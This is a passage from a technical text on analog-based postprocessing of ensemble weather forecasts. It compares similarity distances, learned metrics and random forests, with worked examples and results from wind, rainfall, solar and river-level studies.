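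Suppose today's three members are 10, 14 and 18 °C. On one past day they were 18, 10 and 14 °C, the same forecast in a different order. On another they were 13, 14 and 15 °C. The root-mean-square difference between members in the same position is 5.7 °C for the first day and 2.4 °C for the second. The search therefore selects the second day, which has a much smaller spread than today's forecast, over the day with identical values.

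This preference is systematic. If the members are independent draws from distributions with means $m$ and $m'$ and standard deviations $s$ and $s'$, the squared difference between two members with the same number averages

$$(m-m')^2 + s^2 + s'^2.$$

Today's spread $s$ adds the same amount to the distance for every past day, so it does not affect the ranking. The past spread $s'$ adds to the distance even when it equals today's. With many members, the search therefore favours past days with a small spread, and on an uncertain day it selects analogs with too little spread. Comparing only the ensemble means would be less harmful.

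Sorting the members from lowest to highest before comparing them removes the problem. Both 10, 14, 18 and 18, 10, 14 become 10, 14, 18, so the distance between them is zero. If an ensemble combines several models, the forecaster can sort the members within each model, because the model a member comes from carries information. Sorting all the members together would also discard information if each member has its own version of the physics.

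The sorted comparison is also the Wasserstein distance for a single margin. With $K$ members in each ensemble and $x_{(k)}$ as the $k$-th lowest value,

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(x_{(k)}-y_{(k)}\right)^2}.$$

Pairing the members of two ensembles in sorted order gives the smallest total squared difference. For members $a<b$ of one ensemble and $c<d$ of the other, pairing $a$ with $d$ and $b$ with $c$ gives a total $2(b-a)(d-c)$ larger than pairing $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $d$. Uncrossing such pairs therefore never raises the total, and once no crossed pairs are left, the members are paired in order.

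### Distances between whole ensembles

The energy distance needs no pairing of members. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from one ensemble, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other, it is

$$D_E = 2E|X-Y| - E|X-X'| - E|Y-Y'| = 2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-G(z)\bigr)^2dz,$$

where $F$ and $G$ are the cumulative distributions of the two ensembles. (Some authors take the square root, which does not change the ranking.) The integral is the rise in expected CRPS from the formula of Pic and colleagues, so a search by energy distance selects the past ensembles that would cost the least in CRPS as substitutes for today's, if today's ensemble were correct.

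In the next example, today's members are 9, 9, 9 and 13 °C, with a mean of 10 °C and a spread of 2 °C. The archive holds three candidates.

| Past day | Members (°C) | Mean (°C) | Spread (°C) | Schefzik's criterion | Wasserstein distance | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 11, 11, 11 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| B | 10, 10, 10, 14 | 11 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| C | 8.3, 8.3, 11.7, 11.7 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 1.58 | 0.85 |

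Schefzik's criterion selects day A, whose ensemble is the mirror image of today's, with the outlier on the cold side. The Wasserstein distance selects day B, whose ensemble has the same shape as today's but is one degree warmer. The energy distance selects day C, whose members form two equal groups.

For day A, the 16 pairs made of one member from each ensemble differ by 2.25 °C on average. Two draws from the same ensemble differ by 1.5 °C on average on either day, so the energy distance is $2 \times 2.25 - 1.5 - 1.5 = 1.5$ °C.

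The two distances rank B and C differently because the energy distance squares the gap between the cumulative distributions. At any temperature between 9 and 10 °C, three quarters of today's members are colder but none of day B's are, so that degree contributes $0.75^2 = 0.56$ to the integral. Day C differs from today over a wider range, 4.7 °C in all, but over most of it the gap is only a quarter, which contributes $0.25^2 = 0.06$ per degree. The energy distance therefore increases less when one member is in a very different place than when most members shift slightly. The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far each member has to move.

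Neither number reflects that day B differs from today only by a uniform shift, which the forecaster could subtract from day B's observation with the kind of correction that Alessandrini and colleagues use for extreme forecasts. Days A and C differ from today in shape, which a shift cannot correct.

With several margins, sorting no longer solves the pairing problem, because members may be ordered differently at different stations. Sorting each margin separately would break up the members and lose the dependence between margins. Le Coz and colleagues instead treat each member's whole time series as one point and look for the way of moving one set of points onto the other with the least total movement. The energy distance extends more simply, using the straight-line distance between members as the energy score does. For the earlier pair of two-station ensembles that differ only in their dependence,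 Schefzik's criterion is zero and the energy distance is 1.17.

These comparisons are unreliable when ensembles are small and there are many margins. By the earlier box calculation, a box around one member that contains a fiftieth of all cases has to cover 72 percent of the range in each of twelve independent margins. Few members then have a close partner, so two ensembles from the same distribution can have a large Wasserstein distance. The energy distance between two such ensembles of $K$ members averages $2/K$ times the average distance between two members, or 4 percent of that distance for 50 members, regardless of the number of margins. The multivariate normal approximation of Le Coz and colleagues reduces the sampling problem but cannot represent two-peaked or skewed distributions.

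Le Coz and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to merge four models' forecasts of weekly weather in European winters. The merged forecast had about the same average CRPS as simply pooling the members, although it was more often the better of the two. This is some evidence that the distance describes ensembles sensibly, but little evidence of how well it would select analogs. The studies of the hybrid method and of the earlier searches by member, mean or spread did not test whether a full Wasserstein or energy distance would find better past days.

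### Comparing the course of a forecast

Two forecasts can have the same mean and spread at a given hour but follow different courses over time. A river at 300 cm, for example, may be rising towards a flood or falling after one. The time window in the analog ensemble distance captures some of this difference. Hemri and Klein (2018), in *Analog-Based Postprocessing of Navigation-Related Hydrological Ensemble Forecasts*, argue that water level forecasts should be compared over the entire hydrograph, the curve of the level over time. A river's level depends strongly on its level in the preceding hours, so similar cases should have curves of similar shape.

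Subtracting one curve from another hour by hour works poorly when the flood wave arrives at a different time in each. In the following invented example, a forecast gives the water level in cm every six hours.

| Forecast | Levels (cm) | Sum of differences, hour by hour | Dynamic time warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 200, 200, 260, 230, 210 | | |
| Past day P | 200, 250, 230, 210, 210 | 100 | 10 |
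| Past day Q | 210, 210, 240, 230, 220 | 50 | 50 |

Day P has nearly the same wave as today, but six hours earlier, while day Q has a much flatter wave at the right time. The sum of the hour-by-hour differences is smaller for Q, so this criterion selects Q.

Dynamic time warping, which Sakoe and Chiba published in 1978 for recognising spoken words, allows the program to stretch and compress the time axis before it compares the levels. It may pair one value with several consecutive values of the other series, as long as the pairs never run backwards in time and every value has a partner. With $a_i$ as today's levels and $b_j$ as the past ones, the program fills a grid using the rule

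$$D(i,j) = |a_i-b_j| + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

Each cell holds the lowest total cost of aligning the two series up to that point. The program starts in the top left corner with the difference between the two first values. For every other cell, it adds the local difference to the cheapest neighbour above, to the left or diagonally between them. For day P the grid is:

| Today (down), day P (across) | 200 | 250 | 230 | 210 | 210 |
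|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | **0** | 50 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| 200 | **0** | 50 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| 260 | 60 | **10** | 40 | 90 | 140 |
| 230 | 90 | 30 | **10** | 30 | 50 |
| 210 | 100 | 70 | 30 | **10** | **10** |

The number in the bottom right corner is the distance, 10 cm, and the bold cells show the alignment that gives it. Today's first two values both pair with the first past value, the two peaks pair with each other and differ by 10 cm, and the falling levels match exactly. Stretching time does not help for day Q because its peak is too low, so the distance stays at 50 cm. Dynamic time warping therefore selects day P.

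Stretching adds nothing to the distance, so the method cannot distinguish a short flood from a long one. The series 200, 260, 260, 260, 210 and 200, 200, 260, 210, 210 have a distance of zero, although the first flood stays at its peak for twelve hours longer. Hydrologists may want this tolerance when they follow a wave along a river. Geertsema (2018) used dynamic time warping to trace flood waves around a confluence on the Meuse. The tolerance can be a drawback for selecting analogs, because a user may need to know when the water will reach a certain level.

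Two measures from hydrology do take timing into account. The series distance divides each curve into peaks, troughs, rising limbs and falling limbs, and matches them with those of the other curve. It then measures the corrections in timing and level needed to make the curves agree. The hydrograph matching algorithm connects each point of one curve to a point of the other, allowing moderate shifts in time, and adds up the lengths of the connections. According to Baran and colleagues, both aim to imitate how a hydrologist judges two curves. Hydrologists usually apply them to a simulated and an observed curve, whereas an analog search applies them to two forecasts.

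### Choosing training cases for the Rhine

Hemri and Klein used all three measures to select training cases for EMOS forecasts of water levels on the Rhine, which shipping companies use to decide how much their vessels can safely carry. At three gauges, EMOS trained on forecasts with similar hydrographs compared favourably with two reference versions. One was trained on cases from the same season, and the other on cases from the same runoff regime, meaning the same type of forecast curve.

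Baran and colleagues repeated the exercise at one of the river's gauges, Kaub, and asked whether a more flexible method than EMOS would benefit as much. Their forecasts covered 2008 to 2015, with hourly lead times from 1 to 120 hours. The 79 ensemble members came from running a hydrological model on four sets of weather forecasts, with 1, 51, 16 and 11 members. The raw ensemble was much too narrow, with strongly U-shaped rank histograms.

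The flexible method was Bayesian model averaging (BMA), which places a small distribution around each member and adds them up:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k\, g(x \mid \alpha_k+\beta_k f_k,\ \sigma).$$

Here $f_k$ is the forecast of member $k$, the coefficients $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ correct its bias, $g$ is a normal distribution cut off at the lowest and highest plausible levels, and the weights $\omega_k$ add up to 1. The forecast can therefore have several peaks when the members form separate groups. The members within each of the four sets are exchangeable, so they share one weight and one pair of coefficients. This leaves 12 coefficients to estimate, compared with 7 for EMOS.

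Baran and colleagues first trained BMA and EMOS on the latest 100 days, and BMA had a significantly lower CRPS at almost all lead times. When they instead trained both methods on the 100 dates whose forecasts were most similar to the current one, most of this advantage disappeared. The skill score of BMA relative to EMOS was then between −0.012 and 0.008, so the two never differed by much more than one percent. The table shows at how many of the 120 lead times each method did better.

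| Similarity measure | BMA had the lower CRPS | BMA significantly better | EMOS significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series distance | 60 | 46 | 11 |
| Hydrograph matching algorithm | 82 | 47 | 8 |
| Dynamic time warping | 80 | 41 | 14 |

Analogs also improved BMA, but less than they improved EMOS. BMA trained on analogs had a significantly lower CRPS than BMA trained on the latest 100 days only up to about 50 hours ahead. Forecasts are more accurate at short lead times, so similar forecasts are more likely to precede similar observations. Analogs reduced the errors of the median forecast at all lead times. In a formal test of calibration, BMA trained on analogs passed at 21 to 25 of the 120 lead times, depending on the measure, while BMA trained on recent days passed at 9.

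Baran and colleagues think that selecting similar cases strengthens the link between the ensemble mean and the observed level in the training data, which sharpens the EMOS forecast. They cite Hemri and Klein's finding that this gain comes with slightly worse calibration. With good training cases, EMOS and BMA may both already be close to the best that the underlying forecasts allow, so BMA's extra flexibility may add little. They recommend EMOS with analog training cases when a long archive of past forecasts exists, and BMA otherwise.

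The length of the archive probably contributed to the result. Only 100 days of data preceded the first test day, so a search limited to earlier dates would have had to use all of them for that day. Baran and colleagues excluded only dates whose forecasts overlapped with the test dates, which suggests that the search also used later years. If so, the analog versions chose their 100 cases from nearly eight years of data, while the other versions used the latest 100 days regardless of the state of the river. A forecast service starting with a short archive could not expect the same gain.

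The three measures gave nearly the same CRPS for BMA, with no significant differences, although they treat timing differently. All of them compared only the mean curve of the 51-member group. If half the members forecast a flood wave tomorrow and half forecast it two days later, their mean has two low waves that no member predicts, and the search looks for past forecasts with that shape. The study also did not test selecting cases by the forecast level at a single hour. Its results support selecting training cases by similarity, but they do not show how much comparing the whole curve helps.

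## Learning the weights or the distance from data

The similarity criteria described so far depend on a forecaster's judgement about what makes two forecasts alike. Researchers can check that judgement against an archive of past forecasts and the observations that followed them. If forecasts that a criterion ranks as similar often preceded very different weather, the criterion compares the wrong things or weights them badly. Some researchers therefore fit the weights, or the whole distance, to past data, so that forecasts count as similar when similar observations followed them.

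Fitting the weights or the distance matters because archives are short, so the search has to accept past forecasts that differ somewhat from the current one. Suppose that at a valley station, a 2 m/s change in forecast wind changes the observed wind by 1.5 m/s on average, while a 5 °C change in forecast temperature changes it by only 0.1 m/s. A good distance for wind forecasts would allow large differences in temperature to find days with nearly the same forecast wind. The analog ensemble distance with equal weights gives both variables the same influence.

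### Choosing weights by trial

A grid search tests many sets of weights and keeps the one with the lowest average CRPS. To score a set, the program treats each past day in turn as the day to forecast, finds its analogs among the other days, and computes the CRPS against the known observation. Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the ranking of the days, so the program can require the weights to add up to 1. In steps of 0.1, five predictors allow 1,001 combinations, but 227 predictors allow more than 10^17.

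Forward selection, which the Austrian wind study used for its ensemble means, adds the predictors one at a time. With five possible weights for each of five added variables, it takes 25 trials, while a full grid search takes 3,125. However, forward selection can miss variables that are useful only together. For example, temperature and dew point may each be weak predictors of fog, even though the difference between them is a strong one, so forward selection might reject both.

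*Predictor-weighting strategies for probabilistic wind power forecasting with an analog ensemble* (2015) used grid searches to weight the predictors at five onshore and offshore wind farms in Europe and the United States. The predictors came from a single high-resolution ECMWF run and included winds at several heights, pressure and temperature. The tuned version improved the forecasts by up to 20 percent over an analog ensemble that matched only 10 m wind speed and direction, though some of that gain must come from the additional predictors. The best combination depended strongly on the terrain, the local wind regime and atmospheric stratification, so a forecaster can't simply copy the weights from one wind farm to another.

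Junk, Delle Monache and Alessandrini used tuned analogs to train an ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) regression in *Analog-based ensemble model output statistics* (2015). They first used a grid search to choose the predictors and weights that gave the lowest CRPS. They then estimated the EMOS coefficients from the past ensemble forecasts most similar to the current one, paired with their observations. They tested the method on ECMWF ensemble forecasts of wind at 100 m, roughly turbine hub height, at six measurement towers.

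The analog-based EMOS had a better CRPS than ordinary EMOS at every tower, by up to 11 percent, and the difference was statistically significant at almost all of them. It also beat an analog ensemble made from the same ECMWF forecasts, and a calibration method that updates its coefficients with each new observation. For rare events, its probabilities were more reliable than those of ordinary EMOS and about as reliable as those of the analog ensemble. EMOS also gained from training on similar cases in the Rhine studies. It is unclear how much of the gain here came from tuning the weights, because all the rival methods also differed from the analog-based EMOS in other ways.

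### Tuning on too few cases

The lowest CRPS in a grid search is partly due to luck. Suppose 1,001 sets of weights are all equally good, and chance makes their average scores over the tuning period vary with a standard deviation of about 2 percent. If the scores were independent, the best set would look more than 6 percent better than average. But similar weights select mostly the same days, so the sets behave like a much smaller number of independent ones. Even the best of 30 independent sets would look about 4 percent better than average.

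A forecaster can avoid overstating the gain by scoring the chosen weights on days that were not used to choose them, as the Austrian study did. The weights may still be poor if the tuning period is short, especially for rare events. Sixty days of tuning data may contain two or three storms, and the weights will then suit ordinary days rather than storms.

### A network that learns the distance

Hu, Cervone and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Weather Analogs for Near-Surface Variables*, replaced the distance formula with a neural network. The network converts each forecast into a list of 20 numbers, and the similarity criterion is the straight-line distance between two lists. The rest of the procedure is the same as in an ordinary analog ensemble, with 11 analogs.

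The network can take in all 227 predictors from the weather model. Its main part is a long short-term memory network, which reads a time series step by step and keeps a running record of what it has read. This part has three layers of 20 units each, followed by a layer that produces the final 20 numbers. *Weather Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting*, the 2021 version of the work, reports that this size was chosen after trying 3 to 50 units and one to three layers.

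To train the network, the program needs examples of forecasts that ought to count as similar. Hu and colleagues obtained them by running the analog search backwards:

1. The program takes a past forecast as the target and looks up the observation that followed it.
2. It finds the other days with the most similar observations.
3. It draws one forecast from those days as the positive example.
4. It draws another forecast from the remaining days as the negative example.

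If $E(F)$ is the list of 20 numbers for forecast $F$, and the subscripts $t$, $p$ and $n$ stand for target, positive and negative, the training minimises

$$\sum \max\bigl(0,\ \lVert E(F_t)-E(F_p)\rVert - \lVert E(F_t)-E(F_n)\rVert + \alpha\bigr).$$

The margin $\alpha$ is how much closer the positive example has to be than the negative one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a positive example at a distance of 1.4 and a negative one at 1.1 give a penalty of 0.8. Once training has moved them to 0.6 and 1.9, the penalty is zero. Both papers print the formula without the cut-off at zero, but $\alpha$ would then be a constant with no effect on the training. The program draws the examples partly at random, because a network trained only to tell a sunny day from a hurricane would not learn finer distinctions.

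Training on observations can correct for mistakes that the weather model makes repeatedly. If the model often misses afternoon clouds, an ordinary search matches a mistaken clear-sky forecast with other clear-sky forecasts. The network could learn from moisture and other variables which clear-sky forecasts tend to precede cloudy weather, and place them near forecasts of cloud.

An earlier network by Fanfarillo and colleagues compressed each forecast into a few numbers that retained as much of the forecast as possible, and the program then searched for analogs among the compressed forecasts. This saved memory and computing time, but on average it did not beat the ordinary analog ensemble. Hu and colleagues point out that such compression keeps the information that best describes the forecast, whether or not that information affects the outcome.

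Similar observations can also come from different weather. A wind of 5 m/s may come from a passing front or a breeze on a settled day. This doesn't matter to someone who needs only the wind, but the temperature and rain on the selected days may differ. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for wind and solar radiation, and suggest that a single network could serve both if its training compared a combination of the two.

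### What the network gained in Pennsylvania

Hu and colleagues used forecasts up to 84 hours ahead from an operational American weather model, and observations of wind and solar radiation from one station near Pennsylvania State University. They trained the network on data from 2011 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019. They compared it with two analog ensembles, one with five predictors weighted by a grid search and one with all 227 predictors weighted equally.

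The network had the lowest CRPS and the lowest error in the ensemble mean for both quantities. Its advantage over the equally weighted version was statistically significant at most lead times in the first 24 hours. The paper does not report a significance test against the five tuned predictors, the comparison that matters most to someone who already uses analogs.

They also checked calibration at the station. For wind, the rank histogram of the network's forecasts was almost flat, while the other two versions forecast slightly too little wind and had slightly too wide ensembles. For solar radiation, the ensembles from the network and the tuned version were both a little too narrow and too low. When the ensemble spread was large, the network reduced the forecast error but hardly changed the spread, which left those ensembles too wide.

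In a wider test, Hu and colleagues made forecasts for 1,225 grid cells covering Pennsylvania. The table gives the percentage reduction in the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean compared with the raw model. A negative number means the error grew.

| Method | Solar radiation | Surface wind | Wind at 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 predictors, equal weights | −2.8 | −30.8 | −34.1 |
| 5 predictors, tuned weights | 15.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
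| Network trained at one place | 13.5 | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| Network trained at 100 places | 17.5 | 15.7 | 13.2 |
| Several networks, grouped by average wind | – | 13.3 | 13.1 |

In the first row, the analog ensemble used all 227 predictors without weights and forecast the wind much worse than the model it was meant to correct.

The third row is relevant to overfitting. The network has roughly 27,000 parameters, and one station supplies only about 2,900 daily forecasts for training, although each covers several dozen lead times. Hu and colleagues stopped training when the score on separate validation data no longer improved, and they reserved 2019 for testing. With these precautions, the network did well at the station itself in the test year. But a network trained at one place did not improve the wind forecasts for the rest of the state, so what it had learned was partly local. Training on 100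 places solved this problem, and the network then had a lower error than the tuned analog ensemble at more than 85 percent of the locations compared.

These errors are relative to the model's own analysis, its best estimate of current conditions, because few stations measure the required quantities. The analysis shares some of the model's biases, so the gains may differ at real wind farms. The statewide test also did not examine calibration.

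### When the weather model changes

Any archive of operational forecasts mixes several versions of the model. The American model received minor updates every few months, so a forecast from 2011 may contain different errors from one made in 2018. Hu and colleagues tested how this affects the search with archives of one, two, four and eight years. The analog ensemble with five tuned predictors performed best with four years and slightly worse with eight, while the network kept improving. They conclude that the network is less affected by model updates because it can place two forecasts close together even if different model versions produced them.

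The evidence for this is limited because the differences were small and the test covered only late morning at one station. The grid search and the network also both used all eight years for fitting, regardless of the length of the archive they then searched, so the test does not show how well either would work after a model update made later than the fitting. A forecaster would probably have to refit both, which Hu and colleagues estimate takes less than two hours for the network. Reforecast archives such as Hamill and Whitaker's avoid the problem because they come from a single model version.

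Another objection to a learned distance is that 20 abstract numbers don't show why two forecasts count as similar. The search still returns dates, so a forecaster can look at the weather on those days. The 2021 paper examines one such case, solar radiation on the partly cloudy afternoon of 8 August 2019. It plots the past forecasts twice, first by two of the original variables and then by two of the learned numbers. The 11 forecasts with the most suitable observations were scattered across the first plot and clustered near the target in the second, but the network selected none of them.

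### Learned maps of where to match

Some recent methods learn a distance that people can interpret. Landsberg, Newman and Barnes (2025) forecast the jet stream and North American temperatures one to two months ahead. At that range, the distant ocean may matter more than the local weather, and it is hard to know in advance which parts of the globe to compare. Their archive consists of simulated climate states rather than past forecasts, and what happened next in the simulation serves as the outcome. With 19 simulations of 251 years each, the archive is far longer than the observational record.

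The method learns a mask, which is a map with one weight for every grid point. If $x_g$ and $x'_g$ are the values of two climate states at point $g$, and $m_g$ are the weights, the distance is

$$D = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} m_g^2\,(x_g-x'_g)^2,$$

where $G$ is the number of points. The weights have to average 1, so the training can move weight from one region to another but cannot raise it everywhere. During training, the program takes pairs of states and adjusts the mask until $D$, multiplied by a constant and shifted, predicts how different the two states become in the target region a month or two later.

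For summer temperatures in the American Midwest, the learned mask gave a higher CRPS skill score than the other approaches, which included analogs matched over the whole globe and analogs matched only in the target region. The score was 5 percent higher in tests on simulated climate and 48 percent higher in tests on a reconstruction of actual weather since 1940. These are relative increases in a small score, and Landsberg and colleagues describe the skill over climatology as modest. The advantage was larger for forecasts of unusually hot or cool months.

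The mask for winter winds over the North Atlantic gave high weight to the eastern tropical Pacific, where El Niño develops, and to the Philippine Sea, which also influences Atlantic weather. Landsberg and colleagues then set parts of the mask to zero and measured the skill. Removing the Northern Hemisphere or the ocean temperatures caused some of the largest losses of skill. Setting the lowest weights to zero improved skill slightly. This implies that many of the points in the search had contributed only noise.

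*Multi-Year-to-Decadal Temperature Prediction using a Machine Learning Model-Analog Framework* (Fernandez and Barnes, 2025) used the same idea to forecast annual temperatures in five regions one to ten years ahead. The archive held over 100,000 simulated years from 29 climate models, and the forecasts were tested on observations from 1931 to 2023. The average CRPS skill score over climatology was 0.128 with the learned mask, 0.107 when matching the whole globe and 0.087 when matching only the target region. For the ensemble mean, the learned mask was only slightly better than global matching (0.256 against 0.251). Retraining the mask on observations from 1956 to 1998 made almost no difference. Fernandez and Barnes suggest that either the models' biases are negligible here or there are too few observations to correct them.

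Both studies evaluated the forecast distributions with the CRPS or the Brier score and did not present rank histograms. Fernandez and Barnes inferred that the spread of the full set of climate simulations was too wide, because the set had the best ensemble mean but a worse CRPS than climatology. Selecting analogs narrowed the spread.

Training such a distance on the squared difference between outcomes can undervalue the ensemble spread. In the earlier example of calm and uncertain days, all days have the same expected outcome, and the standard deviations are 1 and 3. The squared difference between two outcomes then averages the sum of the two variances, which is 2 for two calm days, 18 for two uncertain days and 10 for one of each. Pairs of the same kind therefore average 10, the same as mixed pairs. Because matching the spread does not reduce the average squared difference, the training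 would give the spread no weight, although matching it improves the CRPS.

A grid search that minimises the CRPS would detect this gain. Hu and colleagues' triplets would also provide some information, because about 65 percent of the days whose observation nearly matches the target's would be of the same kind.

### Random forests as a learned similarity

A random forest consists of hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorts past days into small groups called leaves. To build a tree, the program takes a random sample of the past days and finds the split into two groups that makes the observations within each group most alike, as measured by the sum of squared deviations from each group's average. Among the eight days in the first example (A to H, with one station's temperatures), the best split on the ensemble mean separates the cold day B from the rest, which reduces the sum from 30.9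 to 11.6. The program then splits each group in the same way until the groups are small. At every split it considers only a random selection of the predictors, so the trees differ.

Today's forecast also ends up in one leaf of each tree. The past days in that leaf share a weight of 1, and the forest averages these weights over all the trees. With $B$ trees, and $R_b(x)$ as the leaf of tree $b$ that contains today's forecast $x$, the weight of past day $i$ is

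$$\omega_i(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{I\bigl(i\in R_b(x)\bigr)}{|R_b(x)|},$$

where $|R_b(x)|$ is the number of days in the leaf. Past days that often share a leaf with today's forecast therefore count as similar to it. The weighted observations form the forecast, a method that statisticians call a quantile regression forest.

The next table continues the temperature example with three invented trees. The third tree splits on cloud cover as well as temperature, so it puts days E and F together.

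| Past day | Observed (°C) | Share in tree 1 | Share in tree 2 | Share in tree 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 9.8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.42 |
| A | 10.9 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| F | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.17 |
| C | 11.4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| G | 12.3 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.08 |

Days E, A and F were colder than 11 °C, so the forest gives an 83 percent chance of a temperature below 11 °C, compared with 50 percent from the four equally weighted analogs.

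A leaf is a box like the one in the earlier calculation of the distance to the closest days, but its sides can have different lengths. A tree makes the box narrow in the predictors that affect the outcome and leaves it wide in the others, so adding a useless predictor does little harm. The forest needs no separate search for weights, and a forecaster can list the past days that contributed most to a forecast.

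### Analogs against forests for rain in France

Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues compared analogs, forests and EMOS in *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting*. They used a 35-member ensemble to forecast six-hour rainfall 51 hours ahead at 87 French stations from 2012 to 2015. The full set of about 60 predictors included the mean, standard deviation and deciles of the ensemble's rain forecasts, and forecasts of humidity, wind, cloud and other variables.

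They selected analogs with the analog ensemble distance, which they preferred to the straight-line and Mahalanobis distances without giving scores, and tested four versions of it. The first used only four common predictors: the ensemble mean, the unperturbed member, a high-resolution run and the share of members with rain. The other three used all the predictors, weighted equally, by each predictor's correlation with observed rain, or by how often an algorithm based on random forests selected the predictor across the stations. That algorithm usually kept three or four predictors at each station and discarded those that repeated the same information. The last two versions replace a grid search with methods that need less computation.

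| Method | CRPS | Change from raw ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.469 | – |
| Analogs, 4 predictors | 0.538 | 14.5% worse |
| Analogs, all predictors, equal weights | 0.528 | 12.4% worse |
| Analogs, weights from correlation | 0.528 | 12.4% worse |
| Analogs, weights from forest selection | 0.525 | 11.8% worse |
| EMOS, best of three distributions | 0.422 | 10.0% better |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.421 | 10.3% better |
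| Gradient forest | 0.413 | 11.9% better |

A gradient forest chooses its splits to separate days above and below a given quantile, rather than days with different averages. Taillardat and colleagues see a benefit in the weights from forest selection, but the improvement over equal weights is 0.003, and they report an estimation error of up to 0.006 for each score. Weighting made far less difference than the choice between analogs and the other methods.

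The analogs were well calibrated, with most of the raw ensemble's bias removed and about the right spread. But they separated wet periods from dry ones poorly, whether the threshold was 0.2 mm or 15 mm of rain. This is expected when the matches are too distant and the forecast drifts towards climatology.

Taillardat and colleagues suggest that four years of data were too few for analogs, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the forests and EMOS were trained on the same four years. The analogs also had an easier test, since they could use every day except the one being forecast, while the forests were trained without the whole month around it. The number of predictors doesn't explain the result either, as the version with four predictors did worst. One likely cause is the time window. The distance compared forecasts for the day before and the day after as well as for the target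 day, so two thirds of the values compared were for other days, whose weather is a poor guide to how much rain falls in a particular six hours.

Like analogs, forests cannot forecast more rain than the largest amount in the archive. Taillardat and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth distribution with a long upper tail to the forest's weighted observations. The gradient forest's CRPS was 0.413 with or without the tail, but the extended forests were the best at identifying periods with more than 15 mm of rain.

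## Does using more of the ensemble improve the forecast?

Adding the spread or the individual members to a search that already matches the ensemble mean gives it more information, but in a short archive it also loosens the match on the mean. Which effect is larger depends on the ensemble and the archive, so researchers have to measure it. Odak Plenković and colleagues tested this most directly in the Austrian wind study discussed earlier. They ran six versions of the analog search on the same ensemble, each comparing a different set of forecast values.

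### Six searches on the same wind forecasts

The 17-member ensemble predicted the wind at 10 m once a day, in hourly steps up to 72 hours ahead. The archive covered 2015 and 2016, and the test covered January and July 2018 at 29 stations, mostly in or near the Alps. Every version used the analog ensemble distance, with a window of one hour on either side of the target time, and kept 17 past observations. The six-variable versions used wind speed and the five other weather variables from the weight tuning.

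Two EMOS regressions served as references. The simple one used only the mean and spread of the wind forecasts and trained on the latest 30 days. The full one could use the means and spreads of all six variables, trained on the whole archive and included seasonal terms. A selection algorithm dropped the predictors that did not help.

The table gives the CRPS in m/s and the Brier skill score for winds above 5 m/s, which occurred in 18 percent of cases in January and 9 percent in July. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the version with means and spreads. Odak Plenković and colleagues tested significance at the 95 percent confidence level by resampling blocks of the test data 1,000 times.

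| Method | Values compared or used | CRPS, January | CRPS, July | Brier skill, January | Brier skill, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | – | 1.631* | 1.032* | −0.075* | 0.032* |
| EMOS, simple | Mean and spread of wind | 0.883* | 0.648* | 0.490* | 0.329* |
| EMOS, full | Means and spreads, 6 variables | 0.823* | 0.624* | 0.515* | 0.337 |
| Analogs, control run | Unperturbed member, 6 variables | 0.814* | 0.636* | 0.520* | 0.329* |
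| Analogs, wind members | 17 members, wind only | 0.823* | 0.650* | 0.513* | 0.319* |
| Analogs, means | 6 means | 0.777 | 0.613 | 0.546 | 0.349 |
| Analogs, means and spreads | 6 means, 6 spreads | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.549 | 0.355 |
| Analogs, all members | 17 members, 6 variables (102 values) | 0.769 | 0.612 | 0.555 | 0.353 |
| Analogs, one search per member | 6 values in each of 17 searches | 0.816* | 0.635* | 0.526* | 0.325* |

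Replacing the control run with the ensemble mean lowered the CRPS by 4.5 percent in January and 3.6 percent in July. Adding the six spreads lowered it by another 0.6 and 0.5 percent. Using all 102 values lowered it by a further 0.4 percent in January but raised it by 0.3 percent in July. The changes from adding the spreads and from using all 102 values are too small for the test to detect. In January, for example, the confidence interval for means and spreads ran from 0.765 to 0.779, which includes the scores of both the means alone and all members.

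Adding the spreads to the means brought a few small but significant gains. The correlation between the forecast and the observed wind rose from 0.861 to 0.863 in January and from 0.770 to 0.774 in July. The dispersion error, the part of the error that comes from imperfect correlation, fell from 1.156 to 1.145 m/s in July. These gains are in the central forecast, whereas the spread is usually added to improve the estimate of uncertainty.

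The search that used only wind members did worst of all the analog versions, even though it included every member. Odak Plenković and colleagues conclude that a search needs more than one variable because additional variables help distinguish seasons and weather situations.

### Spread, reliability and strong wind

The next table compares the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean with the average spread, both in m/s. Odak Plenković and colleagues treat equal values as ideal, but in a calibrated 17-member ensemble the error should be about 3 percent larger than the spread, because the mean of 17 values is slightly uncertain.

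| Method | Error, January | Spread, January | Error, July | Spread, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 3.070 | 0.850 | 1.794 | 0.651 |
| EMOS, simple | 1.831 | 1.611 | 1.276 | 1.170 |
| EMOS, full | 1.772 | 1.605 | 1.244 | 1.138 |
| Analogs, control run | 1.766 | 1.776 | 1.272 | 1.318 |
| Analogs, wind members | 1.749 | 1.663 | 1.307 | 1.256 |
| Analogs, means | 1.659 | 1.672 | 1.225 | 1.253 |
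| Analogs, means and spreads | 1.650 | 1.667 | 1.219 | 1.244 |
| Analogs, all members | 1.647 | 1.641 | 1.218 | 1.190 |
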